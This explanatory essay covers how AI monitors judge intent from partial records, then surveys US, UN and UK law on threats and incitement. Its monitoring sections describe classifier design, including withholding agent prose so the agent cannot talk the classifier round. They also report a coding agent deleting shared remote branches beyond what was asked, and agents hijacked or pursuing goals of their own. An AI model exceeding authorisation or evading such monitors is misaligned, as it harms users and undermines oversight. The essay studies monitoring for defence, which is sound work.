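# How AI monitors should judge intent when the deciding facts lie outside their view

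## What does an AI monitor see, and what is it asked to decide?

An AI monitor is a program that reads what people write to an AI system, or the record of what an AI system has done, and judges whether something is wrong. Some monitors are classifiers, models that do only this task. Others are general language models that follow written instructions. AI companies use monitors because there is far more traffic than people could read. Much of a monitor's job is to judge intent, such as whether a person means harm or whether the user wanted the AI to do what it did. The words or commands it reads often don't settle that. The answer can depend on who is speaking, to whom, after what history and with whose permission, and the monitor may not be able to see those facts.

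Suppose a monitor on a chat service receives one line from an account with no earlier messages: "I'll burn that place down." If the writer is a comedian telling her sister about the club where she performs on Friday, a flag would be a mistake. The same line could also come from a man who lost his job at a warehouse yesterday, is writing to a former colleague, and has a can of petrol in his car. A monitor that lets it pass would then miss about as serious a case as it will ever get.

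In the other case, a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up" a project. The agent lists the branches on the team's server (a branch is a parallel copy of the code that people can change without affecting the main version) and deletes one that several people share. The team may have merged that branch into the main code and agreed that morning to drop it, and the programmer may have had this in mind when she typed the instruction. Or the branch might have held the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, and she meant only the temporary files on her own laptop. Either way, the monitor receives the same instruction and the same two commands.

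Both cases resemble real incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists past incidents with the company's own coding agent, including one in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* (2025) describes a case like the message, in which a 13-year-old American girl made an offensive joke while chatting online with classmates. The joke triggered her school's surveillance software, and she was arrested. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days, WUSF (2025) reported. The head of Gaggle, which makes the software, blamed improper use of the system and said he wished the school had made it "a teachable moment". Whether a 13-year-old is joking depends on much more than her words.

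### Messages and actions

What a monitor reads depends on the kind of system it watches. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which hold a conversation and answer requests, from agents, which use tools in a loop and decide for themselves how to reach a goal. A chatbot leaves a conversation to read, while an agent leaves a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a transcript as the log of the agent's activity on a task: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (commands to outside software, such as one to run code or send an email), and the outputs the tools return. The reasoning is valuable to a monitor because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points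 out, it often reveals intent before any action does.

A monitor may receive much less than the whole transcript, sometimes on purpose. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. But when Anthropic put the missing material back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, so more context does not always help.

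Access to a user's messages varies just as widely. The classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) sees only the prompt and is told to label it "harmful" or "safe" by analysing the user's underlying intent. The human reviewers described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it needs these reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

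The two kinds of monitoring also require different judgments. A monitor reading a user's message has to decide what the person means. The comedian and the sacked warehouse worker have different intentions, and criminal law also gives considerable weight to the speaker's state of mind, though the tests vary by offence and country.

When an agent acts, the monitor usually has to decide what the user authorised, which is narrower than the user's goal. Deleting a shared branch can be part of cleaning up without being something the programmer agreed to. Under the auto mode classifier's instructions, everything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch delete. Why the agent acted matters less. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous (overeagerness, an honest mistake, hijacking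 by planted instructions, and a goal of its own), and the defence against all four is to block the action.

There are exceptions. Some monitors look for agents with aims of their own, and a user can authorise something that is itself harmful, in which case the monitor has to judge the user.

### Where the missing fact may lie

Some missing facts sit in a system that the monitor could query. For example, a command or two could retrieve from the server who last worked on a branch, when, and whether its contents are already in the main code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. The classifier also checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where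 it goes. For messages, the nearest equivalent is what the same person wrote earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to a later one, since a request can look ordinary until it is read alongside earlier signs of harmful intent.

Other facts are known to a person who could be asked. What the programmer meant by "clean up" isn't recorded on any server, but she could explain it in seconds. Coding agents already ask such questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped work on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. The message about burning is harder to settle by asking. Its writer also knows what he meant, but if he intends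 to set fire to a warehouse, he has good reason to say he was joking.

There are also facts that no one can find out in time. The programmer may be asleep while the agent works through the night. The warehouse worker may not have decided what to do, in which case there is no settled intention to discover.

Whether a monitor can find out a fact depends on the fact itself, who runs the monitor, and how much time they have. When Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls made through its API, which other companies use to build on its models, it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were actually executed. It also has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. The customer in each case presumably knows both. Time matters too, because it is easy to find out what the programmer meant while she is at her keyboard but impossible once she has gone to bed, even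 though the branch hasn't changed.

### Abstaining, asking and escalating

Some designs force a monitor to guess when it lacks the deciding fact. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests how reliably language models detect misbehaviour. Its basic monitoring prompt gives the monitor a task and a response, and the monitor must answer "true" or "false", with no option for "cannot tell".

A monitor can also abstain, ask or escalate. If it abstains, it returns no verdict, and a default or another decision-maker settles the case. If it asks, it seeks the missing fact from a system or a person and judges once the fact arrives. If it escalates, it passes the case to a stronger model or a human reviewer, who judges it instead. These options can overlap (a reviewer may well ask the user something), but abstaining requires a sensible default, asking requires a source that has the fact, and escalating requires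 a better judge.

None of them is neutral, because while a case is undecided, the message still either goes through or is held, and the deletion either runs or doesn't. Abstaining on the branch deletion has the same effect as approving it if the default is to allow, and the same effect as refusing it if the default is to block. Abstaining is harmless only when no action depends on the answer. In its autonomy study, Anthropic let the classifying model answer "not inferable", which did no harm because the answers went into statistics and no agent was waiting for permission.

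A monitor that runs while the agent is working has to choose how to respond to an action it flags. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause the agent's session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. Repeated blocks hand the decision back to a person, or end the process if the agent is running without an interface for reaching one. Many monitors read transcripts only after the agent has acted, so they can report that a branch was deleted but can't prevent the deletion.

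This matters more when an action can't be undone. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most wrong approvals can therefore probably be repaired, but the colleague whose only copy was on the branch could still lose it permanently.

With messages, a company can mostly hold back only its own side of the exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions that steer the model's reply, stopping the reply altogether in a narrow set of cases, and acting against the account. None of these stops a man who already has the petrol from setting fire to the warehouse. If his message waits a day in a reviewer's queue, nobody warns the warehouse during that day.

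### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A monitor makes a false positive when it flags a harmless case and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls these false alarms and missed detections. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. In Anthropic's published figures, the auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure is rough, since 17% of 52 is about nine actions. Catching more harmful actions generally means blocking more harmless ones. The quick first stage of the same system, running alone, missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions.

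How far to trust a flag depends on the monitor's false positive and false negative rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are among all the cases the monitor sees. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, and reads 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats. It catches 90 of the threats and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct. If 8,000 of the 100,000 messages were threats, the same monitor with the same error rates would catch 7,200 of them and raise 920 false alarms, and about 89% of its flags would be correct.

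The 8% comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misbehaviour before it happens. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. The invented monitor easily meets both thresholds at a base rate of 8% but falls far short at one in a thousand. *PreAct-Bench* based its 8% on the rate of malicious user queries, the closest available stand-in for misbehaviour by models. For threats of violence on a general chat service, the rate is surely far lower. OpenAI contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions with "much rarer" cases that need caution.

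Organizations that deploy monitors seldom publish enough data to calculate their error rates. Gaggle sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. This shows how often a flag was wrong, but calculating the false positive rate would also require knowing how much harmless writing the software didn't flag. The figures also don't show how many threats it missed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The reversals are mistakes that came to light, but these numbers don't show how many people with a good case never appealed.

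Better models and more careful thresholds can reduce both error rates only if something the monitor sees differs between harmful and harmless cases. Suppose that of every 20 accounts sending the line about burning, with nothing else visible, one means it. A monitor that flags them all is wrong 19 times in 20, but it misses every arsonist if it flags none. A better model or a human reviewer would face the same odds if they saw only that line.

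Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that no monitor seeing only a single run can tell, for every possible agent, whether the agent leaks information it had no authority to use. For any record the monitor might see, they construct a safe agent and a leaky agent that could both have produced it, so either answer is wrong for one of them. A monitor could still be right most of the time, because in practice one explanation may be far more common than the other. How often a guess is good enough depends on how common each explanation is and on the consequences of a wrong guess.

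## Which facts make words a threat or an incitement in law?

Courts have separated threats from jokes and bluster for centuries, with the help of witnesses, cross-examination and time. Many of the facts that decided their cases lay outside the words, so the cases are a good guide to what a monitor may miss when it reads a message. The best-known cases are American. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, so judges who let the government punish someone for their words have to explain why the amendment doesn't protect them.

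The word "intent" blurs three states of mind that these cases distinguish. When the man who lost his job at the warehouse writes "I'll burn that place down" to a former colleague, he may mean to do it. He may instead mean only to frighten the manager, who he hopes will hear about the message, and have no intention of starting a fire. Or he may be letting off steam, realize that the colleague might take him seriously, and send the message anyway, which lawyers call recklessness.

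A person can have one of these three states of mind without the others. An arsonist who confides his plan to a trusted friend intends the violence but doesn't want to frighten anyone. A man who never considers how his message sounds may have none of the three and be at most careless, even if the message is alarming.

To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors generally don't have to prove that he meant to carry it out. Proving that he meant to frighten someone is enough, and in the US a 2023 ruling made recklessness about frightening people the constitutional minimum. A monitor told to find people who "mean harm" is therefore often looking for an intent that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove.

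### Threats from Watts to Elonis

In August 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts joined a discussion of police brutality during a rally at the Washington Monument. He said he had received his draft classification and wasn't going to report for his physical. He added that if he ever had to carry a rifle, the first person he wanted in his sights was "L. B. J." An army counter-intelligence investigator was listening, and a jury convicted Watts of threatening President Lyndon B. Johnson. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969), holding that the government had to prove a true threat and that Watts's remark was crude political hyperbole.

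The justices relied on the political setting, the condition attached to the remark (Watts had vowed that he would never join the army) and the reaction of the listeners, who laughed, as Watts did. David Hudson, who writes on First Amendment law, notes that some lower courts still use these "Watts factors". Of these facts, only the condition appears in the sentence about the rifle. Watts made the vow a moment earlier, and a written record of everything he said would still have left out the laughter.

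The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Watts also had to mean to carry out the threat. It answered that question in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which concerned a state law against burning a cross to intimidate. Barry Black had burned one at a Ku Klux Klan rally, with the field owner's consent. Two other men had tried to burn one in a black neighbour's yard. The Court defined a true threat as a statement by which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat, because the law also protects people from fear and the disruption it causes.

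Virginia could therefore ban cross burning meant to intimidate. But its statute also let a jury infer that intent from the burning alone. Four justices called this a "shortcut" that ignored the context needed to tell intimidation from political expression, and Black's conviction was overturned. A monitor that flags every message containing "burn that place down" takes much the same shortcut, although a flag that only leads to a closer look does far less harm than a conviction.

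The facts of *Elonis v. United States* (2015) are closer to what a monitor sees. Anthony Elonis posted violent verses on Facebook, including one that mentioned a detonator in his pocket and the FBI agents who had questioned him. The Heritage Foundation's *True Threats and the Limits of First Amendment Protection* recounts that he said at trial that rappers such as Eminem had inspired the posts and that he had not meant to threaten anyone. He received a 44-month sentence, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury had only had to find that a reasonable person would foresee readers taking the posts as threats, a standard that would convict someone who was merely careless. The Court held that it would be enough if he had meant to threaten or had known that readers would see a threat, but it declined to say whether recklessness would also be enough. It was interpreting a federal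 statute and did not decide the First Amendment question.

### Counterman and the choice of recklessness

In 2023, the Supreme Court threw out Billy Counterman's stalking conviction by seven votes to two (Howe, *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*). Over two years, Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages were openly hostile ("Die."), but others are hard to interpret alone. "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" could come from a worried parent, and Chief Justice John Roberts joked at the hearing that he might have said it himself. Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A Colorado jury convicted Counterman without having to consider whether he understood how his messages came across, and a judge sentenced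 him to four and a half years in prison.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on what its author was thinking. But before a state can punish the author, it must also prove that he had some understanding of how threatening the statement was. The minimum is recklessness, which means that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his messages as threatening violence (quoted in National Review's *Today’s Ruling in Counterman v. Colorado*).

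Her reason was the effect on people who aren't threatening anyone. If a speaker can go to prison because of how a reasonable person would read his words, he may keep quiet about things he has every right to say. He may fear that he will misjudge how his words sound, that a court will misjudge them, or that he won't be able to afford a defence. The American Civil Liberties Union told the justices about someone jailed for one Facebook comment that could have expressed either outrage or a plan. After an activist described being choked by a sheriff's deputy, the person wrote, "Let's burn this motherfucker's house down".

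Requiring proof about the speaker's mind leaves a margin of safety around such speech. According to the summary in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the majority accepted that the requirement would also make some real threats harder to prosecute. It chose recklessness because a stricter requirement, such as proof of purpose, would let even more of them go unpunished. In a monitor's terms, the Court accepted some additional false negatives to reduce false positives, but limited how many.

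The justices disagreed about where that limit should be. Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception* counts seven who required some culpable state of mind, but only five who accepted recklessness as the general rule. Sotomayor (2023), in a separate opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined in most part, thought recklessness was enough for repeated, unwanted contact like Counterman's. For a single utterance, she favoured a stricter test, under which the speaker must want to threaten or be substantially certain that people will take the words as a threat. She argued that the definition in *Black* already included such an intention, and that there was no long tradition of punishing people for threatening someone by accident.

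Much of Sotomayor's argument concerned the context missing online, where readers may not know who is speaking and can't hear a tone of voice or see an expression. A remark meant for one group easily reaches another with different norms. She worried about a student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, and about members of minorities whose ways of speaking outsiders misread. Racial stereotypes can also affect which words people find dangerous. These are reasons to distrust the judgment of a juror or language model that has only the text.

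Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. She would have kept the objective test, which depends on how a reasonable listener would understand the statement. She argued that neither the value of a threat nor the harm it does depends on what its author privately intended. According to the Federalist Society's summary of her opinion, an objective standard is enough for restricting nearly every other category of unprotected speech. She also thought the test protected speakers well enough, because the reasonable listener has to know the entire factual context. So even her test, the only one in the case that ignores the speaker's state of mind, can't be applied to an isolated message.

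Some lawyers think the Court should never have treated Counterman's case as one about threats. Prosecutors had dropped the charge of making a credible threat before the trial, and the jury convicted him of stalking that caused serious emotional distress. A group of First Amendment scholars told the Court that stalking laws target a pattern of conduct, which may not include any threat. Sotomayor similarly argued that the content of the messages can be irrelevant, as when someone keeps telephoning and hanging up. A single misunderstood joke can look like a threat, but a person who contacts someone hundreds of times after she has blocked him is much less likely to be doing it by accident. The critics fear that stalkers will now defend themselves by saying they never realised how they came across.

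The criticism is persuasive and matters for the design of monitors. Counterman was frightening because he sent so many messages, got no reply and opened new accounts. A classifier that scored each message separately would have given many of them a low score, and it would have missed the pattern even if it had read every sentence perfectly.

### Incitement

Incitement does harm through the people who act on it, whereas a threat harms the person who fears it, so the law looks at the audience differently. Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm. The film showed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. In it, Brandenburg said that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government continued to suppress white people. Only the participants and the film crew were present. An Ohio court convicted him under a law against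 advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law because it punished mere advocacy. A state may punish someone for advocating force or law-breaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. So the speaker must be trying to bring about a crime, the crime must be imminent, and the audience must be likely to commit it.

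In May 1970, after police had cleared antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University, Gregory Hess said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later" (or perhaps "again"). The sheriff arrested him at once. Two witnesses said that Hess was facing the crowd but did not seem to be urging it to go back into the street, and that he was no louder than anyone else. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) because he had not directed the words at any person or group and was at worst urging illegal action at some indefinite future time.

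Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that a man who shouts this at a crowd may well be exhorting it, and that "later" could mean within minutes. He also thought the trial court had been free to disbelieve the two witnesses, and said the majority had "fashioned its own version of events from a paper record". His complaint could apply to any monitor that reads a transcript, but the majority at least had testimony about which way Hess was facing and how loudly he spoke. Without that testimony, the sentence fits either reading equally well.

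The speaker in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) used more violent words and still won. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had led a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi. Charles Evers, its field secretary in the state, warned people that if they broke the boycott, "we're gonna break your damn neck" (Alabama Political Reporter, 2022). The merchants sued, and Mississippi's highest court held 92 defendants liable for all the boycott's economic consequences. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this, applying *Brandenburg* and pointing out that speech can advocate lawless action without being likely to cause it (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co. (1982)*).

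Evers was protected partly because the violence in the record came weeks or months after his speech. The Court said it would have faced a harder question if violence had followed at once. A monitor has to judge such a speech before anyone knows whether violence will follow. A monitor that ranked sentences by how violent they sound would also put Evers's far above Counterman's line about "cyber life", although Evers was speaking at a political meeting and Counterman was writing to a stranger who had blocked him.

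Recklessness is enough to convict someone of making a threat, but not of incitement. Kagan explained in *Counterman* that incitement is very close to political advocacy, so the law has to protect more speech there. A speaker who merely realises that a crowd might riot is usually protected, whereas someone who sends a message despite realising that it might terrify the recipient may not be.

### The Rabat factors and two English tests

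International law reaches a similar result by a longer list. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts meeting in Rabat in 2012 proposed a test for when such speech should be a crime, and OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) sets out its six factors:

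- the social and political context at the time
- the speaker's position, especially in relation to the audience
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the speech
- its extent, including how public it was, how large the audience was and whether the audience had the means to act
- the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is.

Speech must satisfy all six factors before it amounts to a crime, according to ICLRS's *Threshold Test* (2022), a one-page guide to the Rabat plan, so very bad content cannot make up for a tiny audience. As under *Brandenburg*, recklessness is not enough. The plan's reason is that incitement involves a triangle of speaker, target group and audience, in which the speaker is trying to turn the audience against the group. Of the six factors, only the content and form of the speech can be read from the text itself.

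English law has two tests of its own for threatening messages, and the older one comes from a case about a joke on Twitter. In January 2010 Paul Chambers learned that snow had closed Robin Hood Airport in South Yorkshire, from which he was due to fly. He tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, or he would be "blowing the airport sky high". An off-duty airport manager found the message days later. The airport's security staff did not consider it a credible threat, but police arrested Chambers and a court convicted him of sending a menacing message.

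The High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v DPP* (2012). It held that a message isn't menacing if the people who read it, or might be expected to, would dismiss it as a silly joke or empty bluster. For a conviction, the sender must also have intended the message to menace or recognised that it might frighten a reasonable reader. The judges noted that Chambers had not sent the message to the airport, that he was easy to identify, and that a serious bomber would be unlikely to give his followers so much time to report him. Someone who knew the date of his flight would have understood why he was annoyed.

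The newer offence is in section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since January 2024. A person commits it by sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, if he intends someone who encounters the message to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about that. Serious harm covers grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration and serious financial loss. The maximum sentence is five years. Nobody has to have felt any fear, and the sender need not be the person who would do the violence. (Section 192 of the same Act governs how platforms judge whether a message is illegal.)

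This is close to the American rule, and liability again depends largely on the sender's state of mind. Chambers's tweet literally threatened to blow up an airport, so his defence under section 181 would probably be that he did not think any reader might believe it. Higson-Bliss, a legal scholar at Keele University, argues that the new offence will not solve many of the problems critics found in its predecessors.

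### Where the evidence for each element lies

The table breaks the tests into their elements. "Main" marks where the deciding evidence usually lies, and "some" marks where other helpful evidence can lie. These ratings are judgements drawn from the cases, and a particular message can be an exception. For example, a sender who writes "I want you to be scared" states his state of mind in the message itself.

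| Test | Element | The words | The wider conversation or account history | The audience, the relationship, the setting or the speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US true threat (*Watts*, *Black*, *Counterman*) | The statement conveys a serious intent to commit unlawful violence | some | some | main |
| | The speaker meant to frighten, or consciously disregarded the risk | some | some | main |
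| Colorado stalking offence | The speaker made repeated contact | – | main | – |
| | The contact caused serious distress, as it would to a reasonable person | some | some | main |
| US incitement (*Brandenburg*, *Hess*, *Claiborne*) | The speaker was trying to make listeners break the law | some | some | main |
| | The law-breaking was imminent | some | some | main |
| | The listeners were likely to act | – | some | main |
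| Rabat Plan | Context | – | some | main |
| | Speaker's position | – | some | main |
| | Intent | some | some | main |
| | Content and form | main | – | – |
| | Extent | – | some | main |
| | Likelihood and imminence | some | some | main |
| *Chambers v DPP* | Readers would feel fear and not brush the message aside | some | some | main |
| | The sender meant to menace, or recognised the risk | some | some | main |
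| Section 181 | The message conveys a threat of death or serious harm | main | some | some |
| | The sender meant a reader to fear it, or was reckless about that | some | some | main |

Courts can't see into a speaker's mind either, so they infer what he was thinking from facts they can establish. Account history is often the best of these. Whalen blocked Counterman and he then created new accounts, which is strong evidence that he knew she did not want to hear from him. A platform's records would contain both facts, even if a monitor reading one message would not receive them.

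Words alone are sometimes enough to infer intent. Under the old English law on threatening letters, as Sotomayor describes it, a jury could infer the writer's intention from the letter itself, but other evidence could rebut that inference. The accused was present at trial and could supply that evidence. Most people whose messages a monitor flags can't do this before the first decision.

### When only a chatbot reads the words

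Suppose the sacked warehouse worker writes to a chatbot instead of his colleague. He types "I'll burn that place down" and adds that he bought the petrol that afternoon. Few messages would worry a reviewer more, but he has probably not committed any of the speech offences in the table.

A true threat need not reach its target, as Sotomayor points out, so the reason isn't that the warehouse manager never hears of it. President Johnson was not part of the discussion at the Washington Monument, but other people heard Watts. If a threat is what a statement conveys to the person at the other end, there is no such person when the statement is typed to software. The mental element is missing too, because a man who believes that nobody reads his chats neither wants to frighten anyone nor disregards a risk of doing so.

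Section 181 leaves a little more room for argument because it covers fear in any individual who encounters the message, including an employee of the AI company who reviews flagged conversations. If the man knew that such reviewers existed, a prosecutor could perhaps say that he was reckless about alarming one. His guilt would then depend on whether he knew about the reviewers, perhaps from the company's privacy policy, and that knowledge has no bearing on whether the warehouse is in danger.

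Incitement law fits a private chat even less well. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Hess was not advocating action, in the normal sense, because he had addressed nobody in particular. The Rabat Plan draws on a definition of advocacy that requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and a private chat has no public audience. Imminence can also be the wrong test for a monitor. A plan to burn the warehouse in three weeks is too distant for *Brandenburg*, but the delay gives somebody time to prevent the fire.

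The tests do fit some uses of a chatbot. If the man asks it to draft a letter telling his manager what will happen to the building, the letter has an intended recipient, and the request may show that he wants to frighten her. The monitor still can't see whether he sends the letter.

When a user is only confiding in an AI, much of the context that courts rely on doesn't exist. No crowd laughed, as one did in Watts v. United States, and no followers could ignore the remark. The user has nobody to frighten or impress, so his words may be better evidence of a plan than a boast to friends would be. They may also be fiction, or something an angry person types because no one will see it. More information about the audience can't show which of these is true.

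Whether the speaker means to carry out the violence matters here, though threat law can leave that question aside. English law once made that kind of intention a crime, and Justice William Douglas recalled this history as a warning in a separate opinion in *Watts*. The medieval Statute of Treasons made it an offence to "compass or imagine" the king's death, so spoken words served as evidence of a guilty thought. A fifteenth-century innkeeper was reportedly hanged, drawn and quartered for telling his son that he would make him "heir to the Crown", the name of the inn.

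Modern criminal law generally requires more than a thought, such as an agreement with an accomplice or an attempt, and once that has happened the chat may become evidence. An AI company that reads the message before then is predicting whether the man will act. It would want to know whether he really has petrol, can still get into the building, has named a day and has done anything like this before. None of those facts is part of the tests in the table, and whether they justify telling the police is a separate decision.

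## How do law and platform rules handle a judgement made on part of the record?

A court can find out whether a crowd laughed by calling someone who was there as a witness. A social media company has only the post, its stored data about the account, and anything a complainant chooses to send. It can't make anyone answer questions, and it has to judge far more posts than any court could. Section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a rule for companies in this position, and *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), published by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains how to apply it.

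Parliament wrote the rule for search engines and for services where users can see each other's posts. An AI company reading private chats has much the same problem, so the rule is a useful model for a monitor even where it isn't binding.

### The test in section 192

Section 192 (*Providers' judgements about the status of content*) requires a company to use all the relevant information that is "reasonably available" to it. What is reasonably available depends in particular on the company's size and capacity, and on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgement. The company must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed.

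The "reasonable grounds" threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Ofcom stresses that a finding against a post has no criminal implications for the person who wrote it. The company doesn't need to know who that person is. If a user says that someone hacked his account, the post can still be illegal, because the hacker's state of mind is then the one that counts. But a complainant's mere suspicion that someone is committing an offence doesn't meet the threshold by itself. The range between suspicion and criminal proof is wide, and the Act doesn't specify numerically where in that range reasonable grounds begin.

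In an English criminal trial, the defendant can often raise a defence with a little evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. When a platform company reviews a post, nobody raises a defence on the author's behalf, so if nothing in the record points to one, the company has to proceed as if there were none.

Section 192(7) covers posts produced by a bot or other automated tool. Ofcom explains that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". The company instead considers the conduct and state of mind of whoever controls the bot. If it doesn't know who that is, it considers those of a person it may assume to be in control.

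That works well for a program that sends out a scam its owner wrote, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own words. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to chase a late payment, and it tells the tenant that something could happen to her flat. If the company knows what the landlord asked for, it has little reason to think that he meant to frighten her or realised that he might. If it knows nothing about him, it may well assume that whoever controls the agent meant what the message says. So learning more about the landlord could make the message lawful, although the tenant would be just as frightened. Ofcom defines a bot as software that a person has programmed for a specific or predefined task, which doesn't describe this agent well.

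### One threatening post, step by step

Suppose the man who lost his job at the warehouse posts "I'll burn that place down" in a public thread on a social network, and a former colleague reports it. The steps below follow the guidance that Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists as in force from 25 June to 16 November 2026. Ofcom has since replaced that version, so details may have changed.

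The company may not need to consider the law if its own terms ban all violent language. It can then remove the post under those terms, provided they cover everything UK law makes illegal. In *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), Ofcom predicted that many companies would work this way, at least in part.

A company that does apply the law should look for the offence that is simplest to establish, which may not be the most serious one. For threats, Ofcom starts with section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010, because it is the broadest of the priority offences on threats. This Scottish offence is relevant even if the man, the warehouse and the company are all in England. The moderator therefore doesn't usually need to consider section 181, or decide whether the man wanted a reader to believe he would carry out the threat.

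Under section 38, the moderator first asks whether the post would be likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. Nobody needs to have felt fear or alarm, and the colleague's complaint isn't enough to show that a reasonable person would. The moderator considers whether the man could realistically carry out the threat, how people usually talk on that service, and how he and the others in the thread know each other. Ofcom tells moderators to pay particular attention to humour, including humour in poor taste, and to what friends will accept from one another.

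For a social network, Ofcom counts the following as reasonably available when judging this offence:

- the post itself
- enough of the messages just before it to show what kind of thread it is, and no more than that
- the conventions of the service, or of that part of it, if the company has already identified them
- supporting information from the person who complained, which could include how the two people know each other.

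The limit on earlier messages comes from data protection law, under which a company should process no more personal data than it needs. The man's older posts aren't on the list. Neither are his dismissal and the can of petrol, unless the colleague mentions them. But a company that holds other relevant information should use it, as long as it does so lawfully. The Act makes a company's size relevant, but Ofcom considers that information available to an average or large company is reasonably available to the smallest too.

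The moderator then considers the man's state of mind, without a separate inquiry into what he was thinking. If a reasonable person would be likely to feel fear or alarm, Ofcom accepts that as reasonable grounds to infer that the author had the required state of mind. Scots law makes this easier because recklessness there usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, whereas in the rest of the UK it usually depends on whether the defendant saw the risk. The US Supreme Court rejected nearly the same reasoning in Elonis's case, but Elonis was facing prison, while the warehouse worker may have a post removed.

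Lastly, the moderator considers the only specific defence, that the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. Ofcom gives the example of threatening to go to court over an unpaid debt, but nothing like that applies here.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the first question, which the thread may answer. If the earlier messages are bad jokes about a comedy club, the post stays up. If the man has just named the night manager and said when she works alone, the company has to take the post down swiftly. Ofcom's examples of illegal content include a specific threat of violence from someone who evidently knows where the target is.

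### When the context is missing

The thread may also contain no other evidence. Ofcom's flowchart still ends in either "illegal" or "not illegal", with no option for "cannot tell". Ofcom concedes that companies have no power to collect everything relevant, that they can't always judge correctly, and that in some cases nobody will ever reach a firm conclusion about what the author was thinking. It asks for trained moderators who understand the culture in question and make sensible judgements with the information they have.

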